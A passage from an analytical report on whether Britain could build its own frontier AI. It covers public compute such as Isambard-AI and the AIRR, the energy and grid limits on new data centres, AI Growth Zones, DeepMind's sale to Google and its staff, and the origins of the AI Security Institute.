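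In the amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. It did not say that it had already met the definition. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's statement is more credible than an advertisement, because it appears among the risks and because reaching the threshold would bring extra safety obligations, although a company selling shares has a strong incentive to promise rapid progress.

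The events of 2026 fit a runaway lead less well. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models had a weak third quarter, when OpenAI's Astra impressed users, but Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first again in November. The two companies should not have been changing places if research agents had already made the leader impossible to catch. This is only weak evidence about Britain, because both companies have excellent agents. The Chinese developers are a better test, because they have less access to the best American chips and were still only some months behind in December.

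Compute also limits what agents can do. An agent can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each experiment needs chips to run on. Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in compute spending suggests that it has not found a way around this limit. In that case, agents would help most where chips are plentiful, and the lead would grow as much through spending as through better software. Leicht expects a public rival to need a large amount of compute just to run its own coding agents, so its staff would use part of the inference compute it saved on serving customers.

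Britain could instead rent its research agents from Anthropic or OpenAI, as other software developers do. This would narrow the gap cheaply for as long as Britain kept its access. But a project meant to protect Britain from an American cut-off would then depend on American models for much of its daily work.

### Rich companies that fell behind

xAI and Meta both have large budgets, but Leicht described them in June as struggling. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than three times Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending. Leicht blames "internal melodrama" at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, but this is an outsider's opinion and explains little.

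The case of xAI is clearer because it let one of the best laboratories in the world use its data centre. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter, thanks to its AI business, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Just over a third of its revenue, $5.0 billion, came from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. But SpaceX earned that money by renting out its computers. Owning the chips had not given it a model that customers wanted as much as Anthropic's.

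In 2023 Anthropic was far poorer than Google or Meta, and the £500 million in the Sovereign AI Fund would have paid for its compute for a year and a half. It overtook richer companies because its researchers made good choices about what to build and its managers acted on them quickly. Its seven founders still control 50.1% of the shareholders' general votes, though a separate trust can choose most of the board. A few people can therefore commit the company to a decade of contracts without a finance ministry's approval.

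A well-run British laboratory might make equally good choices, but it could not start now on a budget that was enough in 2023. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, £500 million would pay for about six days of compute.

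## Isambard-AI and Britain's public computing power

Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, is in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and draws just under 5 megawatts (MW), about a 1,700th of the capacity in the deals that InterCapital listed for Anthropic. It is a good research machine but far too small to train a frontier model. The government plans to have twenty times as much public AI computing power by 2030. It would still be well behind the American companies, and electricity for anything much larger may be harder to find than money.

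### Building and running it

In July 2023 the government asked supercomputer operators whether any could host a large AI machine within a year. The University of Bristol had a site with up to 5 MW of power and offered 3,000 chips. Officials then asked for as many as the power supply would allow, and the suppliers, HPE and Nvidia, fitted in 5,448, according to McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods in *Isambard-AI* (2024).

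The team saved time by using a modular data centre, which arrives in factory-built sections. They also chose a science park where planning permission took eight weeks, whereas a city-centre site would have needed at least six months. They had the first 168 chips running in March 2024, about two weeks after the sections arrived.

The team had hoped to install the other 5,280 chips by the end of 2024, but did not finish until June 2025, a year after construction of the main site began (University of Bristol, *Speed in every sense*, 2025). Users gained access to the full machine that August, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. That was two years after the science department first called the university, which is quick for a public project of this size. But by then Nvidia was selling a newer generation of chips.

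The machine cost £225 million, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the total at over £300 million including five or six years of running costs. If every chip worked all the time, the machine would supply 5,448 chips × 8,760 hours, or about 48 million GPU hours a year. Over those five or six years, each GPU hour would cost the public a little over £1.10, or about $1.50. This is less than the illustrative commercial rent of $2 used earlier, so the British state can evidently buy and run AI chips at a sensible price, although it has very few of them.

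It also divides them among many people. About 1,000 research projects and more than 4,000 users shared Isambard-AI in its first year, on work that ranged from dementia diagnosis to animal welfare, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Equal shares would have given each project about 48,000 GPU hours, roughly enough to train the small 10-billion-parameter model in the first section once. In summer 2026 the university's supercomputing centre said in its podcast *Node to Node* that Isambard-AI was the world's 13th most powerful AI supercomputer. That ranking presumably leaves out most company-owned clusters.

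### The rest of the public machines

Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines that researchers and companies can apply to use. Dawn, the other original machine, is in Cambridge and has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government is spending £36 million to increase Cambridge's computing capacity sixfold, as the law firm CMS noted in its *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* (2026).

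In the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, DSIT promised over £1 billion to expand the AIRR from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOP here means a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. The department expected annual spending to pass £300 million in 2029. The new capacity will combine purpose-built supercomputers, which suit training, with rented cloud computing, which suits inference and smaller jobs. Some of this capacity is for the AI Security Institute and for companies backed by the Sovereign AI fund.

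Demand for public computing power already exceeds supply. Start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could not supply that many in a year, even if nobody else used it.

The government has set aside up to £750 million for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh. It is due in 2027 and will replace ARCHER2, the machine that British scientists use for modelling and simulation. DSIT expected the new machine to be powerful enough to rank among the top five supercomputers of 2025. It will run AI work too, but an AI programme would have to share it with the rest of British science.

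### A frontier training run on public machines

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. To find out how long Isambard-AI would need for the same run, one first has to know how fast its chips really are. The advertised 21 exaFLOPS works out at nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. But that speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which rounds every number very coarsely, and it assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. With the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that developers have commonly used for training, and no skipping, each chip manages about 10¹⁵. In a large run, chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption:

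5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.18 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.18 × 10¹⁸) = 2.29 × 10⁸ seconds, or 7.3 years

The machine has an expected working life of five to six years, so it would wear out before the run finished. Some developers now do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, which could at best halve the time. But the calculation covers only a single run and leaves out the experiments that come before it.

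The largest training runs of 2026 were probably bigger. If they grew as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, which is rising fourfold a year, one of them would take Isambard-AI 29 years. This is only a rough estimate, because that spending covers far more than one run.

With 420 exaFLOPS, twenty times as much, the state could repeat the Grok 4 run in about four and a half months. In practice it would take longer, because the public machines will be in different places and some will have chips designed for inference, so they could not all work on the run together. The estimate also assumes that nobody else would be using them. If the largest runs grow threefold a year from 2025, when Grok 4 was released, a frontier run in 2030 will need 243 times as many operations as Grok 4 did, and the whole AIRR would take 88 years to complete it. The DSIT document that promised to expand the AIRR twentyfold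 expected even faster growth, with demand for compute at the frontier increasing 10,000 times by the end of the decade.

Isambard-AI seems much better suited to training a fallback model. It could train the larger example model from the first section, which has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 trillion tokens, in 32 days. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which the whole machine could perform in under four months. Britain could therefore use compute it already owns to train a model that would have been impressive a few years ago, if ministers were willing to delay a thousand research projects.

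### What the £1.1 billion hardware plan buys

In June 2026 the government announced a further £1.1 billion for AI hardware, which its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) breaks down.

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| A new supercomputer for the AIRR | 750 |
| A venture fund for hardware companies | up to 150 |
| Research, prototypes and testing | 120 |
| Training for chip engineers | 80 |
| Research on hardware security | 18 |
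| Total | up to 1,118 |

The new supercomputer is separate from Edinburgh's, though both cost £750 million. Its budget includes £400 million for specialised chips, which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had announced earlier the same day. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) described the plan as building on that £400 million, but adding the two figures would count the chip money twice. The £750 million may not all be new, because the machine belongs to the AIRR and its funding probably overlaps with the £1 billion that DSIT promised in 2025.

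The plan is mainly an industrial policy for British chip designers. The supercomputer will combine several kinds of chip, including untested designs, so that young companies can show customers their products in real use. Of the £400 million, £150 million is for an "advance market commitment", a promise to buy chips before they are ready for sale. On 6 December ministers awarded £146.8 million of this to the British companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million*, 2026). Lumai's processors calculate with light, which could save a lot of energy.

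The commitment is for inference chips, which, if they work, could let Britain run a fallback model more cheaply and with less dependence on Nvidia. They would be much less useful for training a frontier model, which would still need many thousands of general-purpose chips. The three companies will also need foreign factories, because only a few places in the world can make the most advanced chips. The state has invested in Fractile and OLIX through the Sovereign AI fund and is now also one of their first big customers. That will help them grow, but a government order is weaker evidence of a good product than an order from a buyer with no stake in the company.

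A shortage of staff could be another constraint. The government expects the British semiconductor industry to be 10,400 workers short by 2030. Part of the £80 million will pay for a doctoral training centre in chip design and 500 undergraduate bursaries in 2027–28, up from 300 two years earlier. In October HM Treasury added money for chip design in Edinburgh.

### Electricity, the grid and planning permission

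Public machines will be a small part of Britain's AI computing power. DSIT expected private companies to build the vast majority of it. Its forecast, which people often call a target, was that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times what it had in 2025. A $500 billion joint laboratory, discussed in a later section, would need 5 to 6 GW by itself. In the month the roadmap came out, the Tony Blair Institute judged in *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW at the rate it was building, and blamed slow planning, the grid and energy prices.

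The most common complaint is the price of electricity. A Commons committee found that British industry pays the highest electricity prices in Europe, as CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) noted. But at Isambard-AI, all running costs, including staff, make up about a third of the lifetime cost, and most of the rest is equipment. Cutting the electricity price by a quarter would therefore reduce the total by less than a tenth. A company might well choose Texas over Northumberland to save that much, but a government that wanted a machine in Britain for security reasons could pay the extra.

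Money does much less to shorten the wait for a grid connection. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* calls connections the "single biggest blocker". Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* reports that the national system operator has counted 140 proposed data centres, which would need about 50 GW, as much as Britain's peak demand. Some face waits of up to 15 years. Many will never be built, although half have already made financial commitments. Britain would need to connect only about a twelfth of the 50 GW to get from 2 GW to 6 GW, so it has enough willing developers. Its problem is connecting the serious ones while their plans still make sense, because AI chips go out of date within a few years.

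A planned supercomputer in Essex shows that even a fairly small demand for power can hold up a project. The British company Nscale planned to install 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there for Microsoft, four times as many chips as Isambard-AI has and of a newer type. Nscale wanted 50 MW at first and perhaps 90 MW later, but the site may not have enough power until the 2030s (Euronews, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s*, 2026). In October Microsoft pulled out, and Nscale began looking for ways to continue the project (Radar Digital, *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse*, 2026). Losing Microsoft could also disrupt Nscale's plan to sell shares to the public (Wheatley, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, 2026).

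Bristol avoided this problem by building only as much as an existing connection could supply. The government cannot expand the AIRR twentyfold that way on one site. At Isambard-AI's efficiency, 420 exaFLOPS would draw about 100 MW, more than Nscale wanted in Essex. Newer chips do more work per watt and the machines will be spread around the country, so the public plan is probably still achievable. A frontier laboratory would find it much harder, because it needs gigawatts of power and most of its training chips close together.

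### AI Growth Zones and Stargate UK

The government's main answer to these delays is AI Growth Zones, where developers of large data centres get faster planning decisions, help with grid connections and cheaper electricity. The five zones are Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire, which ministers added in January 2026 (UK Parliament, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update*, 2026). DSIT wanted a core group of sites that could each supply at least 500 MW by 2030, with at least one zone above 1 GW.

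The electricity discount is modest. The government estimates that its reforms could save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year. If costs rose in proportion to size, a site a hundred times the size of Isambard-AI would cost more than £5 billion a year to equip and run, so the saving would be under 2%. Faster grid connections would be worth far more to developers, if the zones can deliver them.

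Building showed little sign of speeding up by the summer of 2026. The council that covers Culham, the first AI Growth Zone, approved one relevant data-centre application in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and eight in 2023, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. One district's figures for one year are weak evidence, and a large campus takes more than a year to design. Lanarkshire did better, securing a £300 million investment in August (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026).

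The investment totals that ministers quote for the zones are not always money that investors have committed. In the hardware plan, the government described £28 billion of private investment as "confirmed", but a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* said the five zones had "the potential to deliver" that amount. When ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025, they said it could attract up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later learned through a freedom of information request that this figure was DSIT's estimate of how much investors would have to spend to use all the site's electricity. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres there had received planning permission six months before the area became a zone, and no more were planned. These findings come from *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) by EuropeanPowell,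 a blogger who advised the group on its report, *Zoned Out* (2026).

The North East was also supposed to host much of Stargate UK, OpenAI's plan with Nscale to run AI in British data centres. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. It promised to go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Its regulatory concerns were mainly about copyright, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

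The minister replied that neither energy prices nor regulation had changed since the zone was announced. If so, the most likely change was in OpenAI's own budget. Bloomberg reported that the company was cutting back ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public. High energy prices may still explain why a British project was among those it cut. OpenAI may never have been very committed to the project. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that the company had apparently announced it without visiting one of the key sites.

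There was no sign of a restart by early December, and the owners of Cobalt Park, one of the sites in the zone, were talking to other possible customers. The government has not changed course. In November the growth minister insisted that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

### Hosting a data centre and controlling it

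If all five zones filled up with chips, Britain would have jobs, tax revenue and some of the largest computers in Europe, but it could still suddenly lose access to the best AI. Researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School warned Parliament in July 2026 that Britain could not rely on access to other countries' AI, and having data centres in Britain does little to change that.

A data centre's landlord controls the building and its power supply. The tenant, often an American cloud company, decides who may use the chips. The model's developer holds the weights and decides who may use them. The British government can regulate all three while they operate in Britain, but the US government can also give orders to any that are American. The June order applied according to people's nationality, regardless of where the computers were. If Anthropic had been running Fable in Northumberland,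 people there would still have lost access when everyone else did.

*UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article the University of Bristol published that month, called the cut-off "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". But to be sure of keeping a service going, Britain needs the model's weights as well as a public computer. Isambard-AI could not have run Fable in June, because Anthropic had the weights, though it could have run an open-weight model.

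Even then, Britain would still depend partly on the United States, because the chips in Bristol are American. They would keep working if the United States cut Britain off, but Britain might not be able to buy replacements or build a larger machine.

In an emergency, the government could most easily use the machines it already pays for. DSIT's rules for allocating time on the AIRR include "acting fast in times of crisis", with public health threats and security as examples. Ministers could pause other work on Isambard-AI and use it to run a model for hospitals or the tax office. In a private data centre, they would have to displace paying customers, which would be slow and open to legal challenge unless the government had reserved some capacity beforehand. Ministers could now offer developers in the Growth Zones the grid connections and cheaper power they want in return for the right to use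 a share of their chips in a crisis.

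## DeepMind: the London laboratory that Google bought

Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London and has belonged to Google since 2014. Britain has many AI researchers, and people who think the country could build its own frontier models often cite DeepMind as proof of this. But American companies employ a large share of the best researchers, with pay and computing power that no British public body has offered. Buying DeepMind from Google would cost far more than the government has set aside for AI, and Google would keep the computers that the laboratory uses.

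### Why DeepMind sold

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. By January 2014 they were short of money because venture capitalists had broken promises to fund them (Phillips, 2026, *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*). Elon Musk, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Google all wanted the company. Google bought it for $650 million, about £400 million, and let Hassabis keep the headquarters in London (The Spectator, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*). Hassabis made $136 million from the sale.

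Facebook had offered more money. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him.

It would have been hard for DeepMind to stay independent. Ian Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired what is now the AI Security Institute, discussed the sale in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars in four years to carry out the same plan alone, at a time when investors rarely put that much into a company with no revenue. The British government could have afforded that sum, since its Sovereign AI Fund is larger today. But there is little sign that anyone in office considered it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found that the government made no formal statement about the sale. Parliament's official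 record mentions DeepMind once in the year of the sale, in a Lords debate months afterwards.

Ministers probably could not have blocked the sale anyway. Under the law at the time, they could normally intervene in a takeover only if the target's British turnover exceeded £70 million, or if the deal increased the buyer's share of a market and left it with at least a quarter. DeepMind had almost nothing to sell, so the deal was unlikely to meet either test. To keep the company British, ministers would have had to offer it money and computers.

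### What Google's money bought

DeepMind had about 100 staff when Google bought it and more than 700 by late 2017, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*. One of its programs beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Another, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of a Nobel Prize for it.

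Hogarth cites a report that DeepMind spent $160 million, or roughly £120 million, in 2016. In 2024 its staff costs alone were £1,012 million, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, which is twice the whole Sovereign AI Fund. Staff costs had earlier fallen from £969 million in 2021 to £595 million in 2022, according to Companies House figures listed on Ossama's personal web page, *Demis Hassabis should be knighted*. Ossama describes 2021 as the peak before a restructuring, so the fall may owe more to how Google arranged its companies than to lost jobs.

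The accounts leave out most of the compute. At the end of 2024 the company's equipment and furniture were worth £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year:

7,400,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 845 kW

Isambard-AI draws more than five times as much. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, and the cost appears elsewhere in the group's accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent, has the profits to pay for them. In March, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) described a parent with that much cash as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for. Anthropic has since raised plenty of cash by selling shares, but it has to keep investors and customers happy to get more.

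The £174 million profit in DeepMind's 2024 accounts does not show that it could support itself. All its revenue, £1,325 million, came from other Alphabet companies, which pay for its research at a price that includes a profit margin. It also relies on a written promise of financial support from Google.

### How much of it is still in Britain

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined laboratory had about 6,000 staff worldwide in 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that roughly 1,000 to 2,000 staff are in Britain, which would be between a sixth and a third of the total. The accounts give no headcount. There is also no public breakdown of the work by country, and teams in several places contribute to the same Gemini models, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of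 Gemini is developed in Britain.

In August 2026 Hassabis became chairman and handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was shifting away from London. Google denied this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

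Google's models had fallen behind by then. Engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding, and its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported that Google's newer models were again competing for the top places in industry tests by the end of November. Kavukcuoglu can take only part of the credit, because Google was already training Gemini 4 when he took over. A laboratory with Google's resources could evidently recover from a serious mistake within months, but a British one would have less money and fewer chips with which to catch up.

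### The researchers Britain has

Without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers drops from 7.2% to 1.9%, according to 2023 figures quoted by the AI Now Institute. With only 100 papers counted, a few successful ones could change these shares, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Britain's strength in frontier research depended heavily on one American-owned company.

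Other American companies have since expanded in London. Anthropic is taking space there for 800 people, OpenAI is enlarging its research office, and both recruit from DeepMind, as FutureSearch notes. This enlarges the city's pool of researchers, since someone who leaves DeepMind can now join another frontier lab without moving away, but a public laboratory would have to compete with all three companies for researchers.

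Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argues that talent gives Britain its best chance. Its universities produce a steady supply of AI graduates, researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree, and American restrictions on foreign students may send more of them to Britain. This is a good argument for a strong AI industry, but it is less useful for judging a frontier programme, because Chatham House counts developers, investors and even users as talent. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and 70,000 could understand their work and help turn it into products. Both numbers must be higher now, but most of Britain's 46,000 annual graduates from AI-relevant courses will never belong to the smaller group.

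DeepMind's accounts give a rough idea of what that group costs in London. If the company had 2,000 staff in Britain in 2024:

£1,012 million ÷ 2,000 = £506,000 each

The average would be higher with fewer staff, and it presumably includes shares and employer's taxes. Senior researchers must get much more than junior ones. Pay at the top of the Californian market is higher still. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account.

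A public laboratory could employ 500 people at £506,000 each for £253 million a year. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spends annually on research, so the country could afford the salaries if it could afford the rest of the programme. The difficulty is political, because ministers would have to defend paying hundreds of public employees several times the prime minister's salary. Even the AI Security Institute, which pays well by civil service standards, offers far less.

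Visas are a smaller obstacle, because the Global Talent visa lets leading researchers move to Britain without a job offer and the Innovator Founder visa is for people starting companies. In June 2025 the government announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund to bring 60 to 80 researchers and team members, in AI and other fields, to Britain over five years. That is £135,000 to £180,000 a year for each person, which has to cover research costs as well as the move. That amount could help a university hire a professor, but it is less than Anthropic could offer.

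Openness to foreign workers still matters, because much of Britain's AI talent comes from abroad. In 2017, DeepMind's 700 staff came from more than 60 countries. A national programme that hired only British citizens for security reasons would exclude many of the people who make London attractive to frontier labs.

### Buying DeepMind back

In *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth asked whether Britain should reverse the sale and make DeepMind independent again. He hoped it would eventually become a non-profit international organisation that developed AI as a public good. He wondered whether the price would be $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion, and doubted Google would sell to a rival at any price.

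Even the highest of those guesses now looks much too low. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own, but investors valued Anthropic, which has slightly fewer staff, at $1.5 trillion in November. A tenth of that, an arbitrary and probably low figure, would be $150 billion (about £113 billion), or some 70 times what the government is investing in sovereign AI. Google also has little reason to sell. Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" in an interview quoted by Business Standard.

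If Google did agree to sell the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, Britain would get a business whose only customer was Google, along with its furniture. It would not automatically get the staff, because other Alphabet companies employ them. It might not get Gemini either, because the company does research for the rest of the group under contract. The sale agreement would have to transfer people, model weights and patents one by one, and after the merger with Google Brain it would be hard to decide which of them belonged to London.

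The new owner would also need computers. DeepMind's researchers use chips that Google designs, and Kavukcuoglu counts these chips among its main advantages, according to Business Standard. Google rents them to competitors, so an independent DeepMind could keep using them. But Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google for compute, and Britain would take on a bill of that kind on top of the purchase price. It would also still depend on an American supplier, which the US government could order to stop providing the chips.

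Google also has data and customers that would be hard to replace. It runs the world's largest search engine and YouTube, and its Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Google can learn where its models fail from how people use them. Britain could negotiate a licence for some of the data, but people would still be in the habit of using Google.

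Britain could not force Google to sell DeepMind under its main takeover law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets ministers block or undo deals that threaten national security. Buyers must notify them before taking more than a quarter of a company in certain sectors, including AI. But ministers can review only deals that took effect on or after 12 November 2020, nearly seven years after Google bought DeepMind. In 2022 they used the Act to order Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, to sell most of a Welsh chip factory that it had taken over the year before.

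Parliament could pass a special Act to nationalise DeepMind. In April 2025 it took one day to give ministers control over British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe, so that they could keep two blast furnaces running. DeepMind would be harder to keep than a steel plant, because its researchers could resign immediately, and its models and most of its computers are probably outside Britain already. The government would also have to pay compensation and face an American administration that has threatened 100% tariffs over taxes on technology companies, a much smaller step than nationalising one.

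The 2021 Act is more useful for preventing another such sale. Ministers could use it to stop a foreign company buying Ineffable Intelligence, for example, if they thought the deal endangered national security. Before the Act passed, the Oxford Internet Institute argued that the government needed to specify which digital assets were strategically significant. Without a published list, founders and investors find it harder to predict which deals ministers will block. The Act also has a gap, because a company blocked from buying a laboratory can often hire its best people instead.

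### Who might join a public laboratory

Recent job moves are the best available evidence of what leading researchers want. In one week of June 2026, DeepMind lost John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, to OpenAI. Two more members of the AlphaFold team, the London-based engineers Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with three colleagues to found a start-up. None of them chose a public body, but no public body was building a frontier model.

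Money was part of the reason. Staff told Nolan that colleagues were joining companies that had not yet gone public, hoping to become very rich when they did. Google offered some people large bonuses to stay. A state laboratory could not match these rewards, although a state-funded company could at least give its staff shares. Anthropic has now gone public, so people can no longer join it in the hope of getting rich from its flotation. The flotation may also have made some of its employees rich enough to take a pay cut for work they prefer.

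Location and independence matter to some people too. Hassabis has kept his base in London throughout and was still happy there in April, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that many colleagues were upset, partly because the laboratory was losing some of its independence from Alphabet. A British laboratory could offer both a British location and independence, but so can a private start-up.

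Disagreements over ethics have caused more open conflict. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 of its employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal. Sofia Liguori, another researcher, left because she feared that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human control over decisions to kill, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

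Other staff stayed and tried to form a union. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's May announcement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Union members were likely to vote that way, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff think. After talks with Google failed, two unions applied on 12 November for a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover about 1,200 people in London by Steinhorn's count, and would be a much better measure of how many share the organisers' concerns.

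The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on weapons and surveillance. A British laboratory could attract some of them by guaranteeing that right in its contracts. But the case for a national programme rests largely on security, and ministers would find it hard to justify spending billions on a laboratory whose staff could refuse to help the armed forces. Researchers who dislike working for the American military may not want to work for the British military either.

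Existing contracts could delay even employees who wanted to move. DeepMind has used non-compete clauses to keep some London staff from joining rivals for months after they resign. Such clauses are generally void in California. Ministers could limit them by law at little cost to the Treasury, but private competitors would also benefit.

Compute would probably be a greater obstacle than pay. In 2014 Hassabis turned down a higher offer because Google could give him more computers, and researchers now need far more of them. If the government gave all of Isambard-AI to a laboratory of 500 people, each person would have about 96,000 GPU hours a year, worth $192,000 at the illustrative rent of $2 an hour. Anthropic spends $7.4 million a year on compute per employee, nearly 40 times as much.

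## The AI Security Institute: what the British state has built

The AI Security Institute is the closest thing Britain has to a state AI laboratory. It employs about 200 people, more than half of them in technical roles, and tests other organisations' models for dangerous abilities. Ministers created its predecessor in 2023 partly to build up British AI, but it soon turned to testing. The institute is good evidence that the state can recruit able researchers and act quickly, but much weaker evidence that the state could build a frontier model, because the institute has never worked on that scale.

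### From BritGPT to testing other people's models

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were calling for a British equivalent. In February 2023 Adrian Joseph, then BT's chief data and AI officer, told MPs that the country should invest in its own large language models, an idea that became known as BritGPT. Labour for the Long Term, a campaign group of Labour supporters, later urged the party to pledge £11 billion for it. That would have paid Anthropic's 2023 compute bill more than 30 times over, though today it would cover about nine months of the company's research.

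Rishi Sunak's government chose something much smaller. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* included "sovereign capabilities" in the taskforce's first remit and referred to making Britain a world leader in such models. The money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers did not promise to train a British model, and £100 million was less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute that year.

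The Taskforce's emphasis shifted towards safety within eight weeks. On 18 June ministers appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair and told him to concentrate on safety research before an international summit that autumn, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They still wanted the Taskforce to "help build UK capabilities in foundation models". But the permanent AI Safety Institute that Sunak announced at the summit in November had the job of testing models. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

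Fear of what the technology might do was one reason for the change. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. He recalled in a *New York Times* profile, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the pace of progress was "surprising even to them". Until then the government had left AI to existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the institute as the government's response to worries that this was no longer enough.

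Money and timing probably mattered too. The summit was only months away, and the companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. £100 million could make Britain one of the best testers of AI models in the world, but only a minor developer of them.

### Hiring around the civil service rules

Ministers promised Hogarth the same "delegated authority" as the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, so he could make decisions without sending each one up through a department. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The founding director, Ollie Ilott, had been a senior official in the prime minister's private office and led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

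The AI Security Institute's technical leaders came from outside the civil service and worked alongside people who knew how to get decisions from Downing Street. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, according to the institute. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In 2025 Leung also became Keir Starmer's AI adviser and reported directly to him, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*.

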